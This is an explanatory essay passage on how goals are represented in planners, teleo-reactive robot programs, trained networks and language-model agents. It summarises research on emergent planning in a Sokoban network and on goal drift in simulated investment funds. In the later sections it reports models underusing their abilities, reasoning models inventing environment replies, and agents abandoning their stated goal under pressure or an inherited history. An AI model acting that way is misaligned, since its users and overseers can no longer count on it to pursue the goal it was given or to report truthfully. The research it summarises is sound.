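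The same problem arises for proofs about the upper layer. Dennis and colleagues' satellite proofs leave out the component that calculates the path. An engineer who wants to prove that the satellite reaches its position therefore needs a second proof about the path and the thrusters, and the assumptions of the two proofs must match.

A further difficulty is that no one can check a program before the robot starts if a planner writes it during the run. Benson found a faulty rule in such a program in the simulated bar world. One teleo-operator described backing up until the robot faced a bar's midline. When this worked, the robot was also on the midline. If the planner relied on this side effect, it produced a rule that made the robot back up whenever it was parallel to the bar. But a robot that already faces the midline moves away from it by backing up, so it would back up forever.

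Benson's solution was to let the planner rely on a side effect only if it follows logically from the main effect. An engineer can verify this restriction once, for all future programs. The programs still depend on correct descriptions of the main effects, which TRAIL has to learn from experience.

Changing the goal can also leave a task half finished. If a robot is carrying bar A when its planner sends it to the charger, it may take the bar with it and block the charger, or drop the bar in a doorway. In TeleoR, a task should give up a robot arm only after achieving a stable subgoal, a result that other tasks will not undo. Having a block in its place on a tower is a stable subgoal, but holding a block in the gripper is not, because the next task will have to put it down. Benson and Nilsson used the same idea in an earlier system that ran one task at a time.

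Reaching the goal can also interrupt an action. Suppose a tower is complete but has an unwanted block on top. As soon as the arm lifts this block, the goal condition becomes true, and an ordinary T-R program stops with the block still in the gripper. Clark and Robinson avoid this with an "until" rule, which stays active until the gripper is empty.

Rules like this make the robot slower to respond. If putting a block down takes eight seconds, the robot may take that long to start on a new goal. This delay may be acceptable when the new goal is to build another tower, but not when a person reaches under the arm, so the designer also has to decide which events can interrupt a task before it reaches a stable subgoal.

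## Does the contrast apply to trained networks and language-model agents?

The programmer of a planner or a T-R program decides where to write the goal, so anyone who reads the code can find it. A neural network instead learns its behavior through training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network performs well. If the network has a goal, researchers have to look for it among those numbers. The user of a language-model agent writes the goal in plain words, but it is uncertain how far those words control what the agent does.

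### What to look for inside a network

On one proposal, a system is goal-directed if it resembles a clear case of goal-directedness in the respects that matter. In the clear case, the system explicitly represents a possible future state of the world, considers a range of plans, compares how likely each seems to bring about that state, and follows the plan it selects. A STRIPS planner comes close to this case, while the bar program has a description of the future state but never considers a plan.

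*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* makes a similar idea easier to apply to networks. It defines an agent as mechanistically goal-directed if an observer can divide its workings into a goal and a process that searches for ways to achieve that goal. An agent is behaviourally goal-directed if describing it as pursuing a goal predicts its actions better than other descriptions do. The essay conjectures that behaviourally goal-directed agents will usually be mechanistically goal-directed too, at least when their goals are complicated and their environments are diverse.

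The conjecture could fail for a maze-solving program, which might search for a route or rely on good rules of thumb. A tester might never see the difference, as with the two tic-tac-toe players. Whether the difference shows depends largely on how many useful results of earlier searches a set of rules can store. Ginsberg and Chapman disagreed about a similar question.

### A network that learned to plan

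In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained networks to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. They gave the networks no planner and no explicit model of what each move would do, but the networks played very well and solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving.

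That behaviour suggests planning but does not prove it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

The network has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. Bush and colleagues tested whether these numbers contained information about two things:

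- **The agent's path:** the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, or "never".
- **The boxes' paths:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one kind of information from a network's internal numbers. For each of the five possible answers, a probe multiplies the 32 numbers by a separate set of weights and adds up the results. It then predicts the answer with the highest total. With only 160 weights, a probe could hardly learn to solve Sokoban by itself.

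The probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than similar probes that read the board directly. This baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a probe that reads one square of the board gets little information. Beating it still shows that the network has brought information about its future moves to that square.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network began with a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. The decoded plans became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation.

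The strongest evidence came from changing the agent's plans. Bush and colleagues designed 400 levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally chooses the short one. In half the levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activations at squares on the short route, and the weights for the direction leading along the long route at its start. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

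| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe's weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's path, probe's weights | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the agent's path are convincing at every layer. The results for boxes are weaker, especially in the first layer, where random weights succeeded in almost a third of cases.

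Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reported earlier evidence of the same kind in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found a plan in the network that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead and had a causal effect on them. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute, and they showed that training encouraged this. Jenner and colleagues (2024) also reported signs of look-ahead in a network that plays chess.

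### A plan or a useful correlation?

A probe can find information that the agent never uses. Suppose the bar robot starts every run with a full battery and always fetches one bar. Its battery reading then roughly indicates how close it is to finishing. A probe could learn to estimate the robot's progress from the battery reading, but the robot does not use that reading to find the bar, so changing it would not change the robot's route.

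If a network represents a plan, changing one step of the plan should change the corresponding behaviour, and the later steps should adjust. For example, if someone blocks one square of a route, the agent should find another way round, including through squares that nobody has edited. The plan should also change when its predicted consequences change, such as when a new wall makes the route impossible.

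The Sokoban network clearly meets the first requirement. There is some evidence that it meets the second, because Bush and colleagues specified only the start of the long route and the agent completed it. But they also erased the short route at every step, so a network that simply followed the remaining arrows might have taken the long route too. For the third requirement, they give examples of the network changing its plan when walls appear or disappear, but no success rate. The evidence that the network acts on plans is therefore stronger than the evidence that it evaluates them.

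The interventions changed the network's planned route but not its goal of getting boxes onto targets. The network can handle more boxes and targets than were used in training because the board it receives shows where they are. In this respect the targets resemble the location in *goto(loc)*. But someone who wanted the boxes in the corners, with no targets there, would have no goal formula to edit and would presumably have to retrain the network. The network seems to plan as STRIPS does, but it serves only one kind of goal, as a T-R program does.

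### A language model in a maze

A similar study of a language model produced less conclusive evidence. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square. The model could see the whole map and chose one move at a time after some written reasoning.

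Before the model began reasoning, a probe could read a rough map from its internal numbers. The probe's best estimates of the agent's position and the goal's position were, on average, less than two squares off, even on a 15 × 15 grid. A linear probe did much worse than a small neural network, so the information was harder to extract than in the Sokoban agent.

Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's mistakes with this decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They interpret these moves as sensible steps based on an inaccurate picture of the grid. Similarly, a robot that drives to the wrong place may be pursuing the right goal with a false belief. However, the real grid explained the model's moves better overall than the single most likely decoded map did.

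The probes also found short plans. After the model had reasoned, they predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before it reasoned, they predicted the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases, though guessing would succeed in just 0.1%.

The model does not pass the test that the Sokoban network passed. When Arghal and colleagues replaced internal numbers with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the model's moves changed only if they replaced the numbers in every layer at once, either at the map itself or just before the model wrote its move. Changing single layers where the probes had read the map had no effect. Replacing every layer's numbers for the map is close to giving the model a different map, so it reveals little about where the model stores its goal. The goal location that the probes found may be part of the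 model's planning or a by-product.

Objects that looked like goals also influenced the model. It always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. When there was no door, and so no use for the key, it still picked the key up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in its instructions.

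### Workflow graphs and agents that plan

A language-model agent combines a model with an ordinary program. The program sends the model a text describing the task and everything that has happened so far, carries out the action the model writes, and adds the result to the text. This cycle is a control loop, and the programmer can decide how much of the task to leave to the model.

In a workflow graph, the programmer divides the task into stages and writes the rules for moving between them. The model does the work within each stage, and the agent stops when it reaches the final node. Alternatively, the programmer can give the model a goal and a list of tools and let it decide what to do next. ReAct, a widely used method of this kind, prompts the model to write a short thought before each action.

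Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, compared the two approaches. One test consisted of 1,034 questions that the agent had to answer by querying a database in the language SQL. Their graph has these stages:

1. **Init:** list the tables in the database.
2. **Observe:** look at the columns of the relevant tables.
3. **Solve:** write a query. If it runs successfully, go to Verify.
4. **Verify:** have the model judge whether the result answers the question, and submit it if so.
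5. **End:** stop.

If a command fails, the agent goes to a separate Error stage with instructions for handling the failure. The ReAct agent instead received four worked examples and decided for itself when to inspect tables, write a query or submit an answer. Wu and colleagues also tested an edited ReAct prompt that followed roughly the same order as their graph, and Plan & Solve, a method in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out.

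| Method | GPT-3.5: correct | GPT-3.5: cost | GPT-4: correct | GPT-4: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan & Solve | 47.7% | $2.38 | 56.2% | $44.70 |
| ReAct | 50.7% | $17.70 | 60.2% | $147.00 |
| ReAct with edited prompt | 57.7% | $18.10 | 57.9% | $141.00 |
| StateFlow | 63.7% | $3.82 | 69.3% | $36.00 |

With GPT-3.5, about half of StateFlow's advantage over ReAct came from a better procedure, since editing the prompt raised the success rate by seven percentage points and enforcing the procedure added another six. With GPT-4, the edited prompt did slightly worse than the original, while StateFlow still gained nine points.

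Wu and colleagues attribute the difference in cost mainly to prompt length, so it has less to do with planning. The ReAct agent resends a 2,043-token prompt at every turn, while StateFlow's longest instruction has 400 tokens. A self-planning agent with a shorter prompt would therefore also be cheaper, as Plan & Solve was with GPT-3.5.

StateFlow also did better than ReAct on a set of command-line tasks, with 36% correct against 32.5% using GPT-3.5, and 39% against 31.5% using GPT-4. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, Wu and colleagues report a 28% higher success rate than ReAct at about a third of the cost. All these results come from 2023 models. Newer models may be better at tracking their own progress, which the graph does for them in StateFlow.

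A workflow graph limits an agent's flexibility in much the same way as a T-R program does. Suppose a user asks the database agent to rename a column. The graph moves from Solve to Verify after a successful query for information, but a rename command is not such a query. The programmer would have to add a rule for it, whereas a ReAct agent could write the command and submit without one.

The final node is also a weaker kind of goal than the first condition of a T-R program. The bar robot stops because it senses that it is holding the bar, whereas the database agent reaches End because the model has submitted an answer, which may be wrong. The last check on that answer is the model's own judgement in Verify.

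### How fully does an agent pursue its stated goal?

An agent with a goal in its instructions might pursue it only half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use their abilities to achieve the goal they are given. Their score is

$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random actions}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{result of random actions}}.$$

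A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if the result is poor.

One task was to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three to five blocks. The model could measure each block any number of times, but the readings had random errors of about 10%, so it needed several for a good estimate. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it always estimated that accurately. If random choices give an average of 15 cm, the simulation gives 18 cm and the model builds 17 cm, its score is 2/3.

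Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

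These tests date from March and April 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. A low score also has more than one possible cause. For example, training may have rewarded short answers, which would conflict with measuring every block ten times.

The score measures performance, not how an agent holds its goal. A T-R robot that used all its skills to get the bar would score 1 without reasoning about the bar.

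### When the stated goal loses its hold

An agent may also begin with the right goal and gradually shift to another, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it in a simulated investment fund. The agent was given a goal in its system prompt, which holds its standing instructions. The goal was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then read arguments for the other goal in news reports and messages from colleagues, but was never directly told to change.

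The main score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 for the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent to pursue its goal and ignore everything else reduced drift significantly in every case.

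In a harder test, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer at the time, always invested its money correctly after the switch, although in the hardest runs it did not sell quite all of its old high-emission stocks.

Arike and colleagues tried to find out why longer periods of pursuing profit caused more drift. They first replaced that period with a repeated token, keeping the text the same length. Drift mostly fell sharply, so length alone could not explain the drift. They then replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. The more of these strings the agent had in its history, the more it failed to act on its goal afterwards. This suggests that models tend to continue the pattern of their past actions, as if by habit,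 but most of the correlations in this test were not statistically significant.

### Newer models and inherited drift

Newer models resist pressure much better, but their own history can still mislead them. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with several models from 2025 in *Inherited Goal Drift*. All showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure, while the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

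Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. The system prompt still stated the original goal, but the history was full of actions that worked against it. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. In a longer version of the goal-switching test, only GPT-5.1 consistently did so.

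Many of the models that failed in this longer test put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Misunderstanding may explain some of these failures. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently when told explicitly that its budget included the stocks it already held, but had trouble doing so otherwise.

Another of their tests is close to changing only the first condition of the bar program. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in its system prompt to reducing emissions but kept its history. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched.

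If someone replaces the goal formula in a STRIPS planner, the planner plans for the new goal, regardless of what it did before. A language-model agent's goal is one passage in a long text that also records its earlier actions, and both can influence its next action. The agent therefore uses a representation of its goal, but unlike in a planner, that representation alone does not determine which goal it pursues. The representation's influence differs between models and can change during a run.

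Asking the agent about its goal is not a reliable check either. Arike and colleagues found that models' stated goals generally matched their behaviour, but several of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested identified the correct goal and still failed to pursue it effectively.

These experiments used a narrow setting with two directly opposed goals, and most conditions had only ten runs. An inherited history had a different effect when Menon and colleagues tested agents in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to decide which patients to treat first. The investment results are good evidence that history can override a stated goal, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

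### Keeping the goal outside the model

A designer can reduce the risk of drift by storing the goal in an ordinary program and using the language model only to supply plans or rules. For the robot that had no rules for closing a door, a language model could write a T-R program:

```
close(door)
  the door is closed                →  do nothing
  the arm is touching the door      →  push
  the robot is beside the door      →  extend the arm
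  always true                       →  goto(door)
```

Once the program is running, the robot does not need the model. It can react as quickly as it would with any other T-R program, and a long history cannot make it drift because the program does not read that history. A programmer can also write the first condition herself and have the model write only the rules below it.

The model can still make mistakes. If the robot is on the wrong side of the door, pushing will open it wider, so the second rule does not have the regression property there. A verifier could find this fault before the robot moved, but only if its description of the robot's actions included which way the door swings.

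Behaviour trees allow a smaller change, because the model can write a single subtree, such as one for picking up a new kind of box, and leave the rest of the tree unchanged.

A BDI agent could query a language model when its plan library contains no suitable plan. For the goal Holding(A), the model might return a plan to move a chair out of the way and then reach for the bar. The agent can check each action's preconditions against its beliefs before executing it, and afterwards it checks whether Holding(A) is true instead of relying on the model's report. The database agent's final node has no such independent test of success.

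This division of labour works only if the model can find suitable rules. In Wen and colleagues' real-time games, the code that DeepSeek R1 wrote in advance helped only where a simple algorithm was enough.
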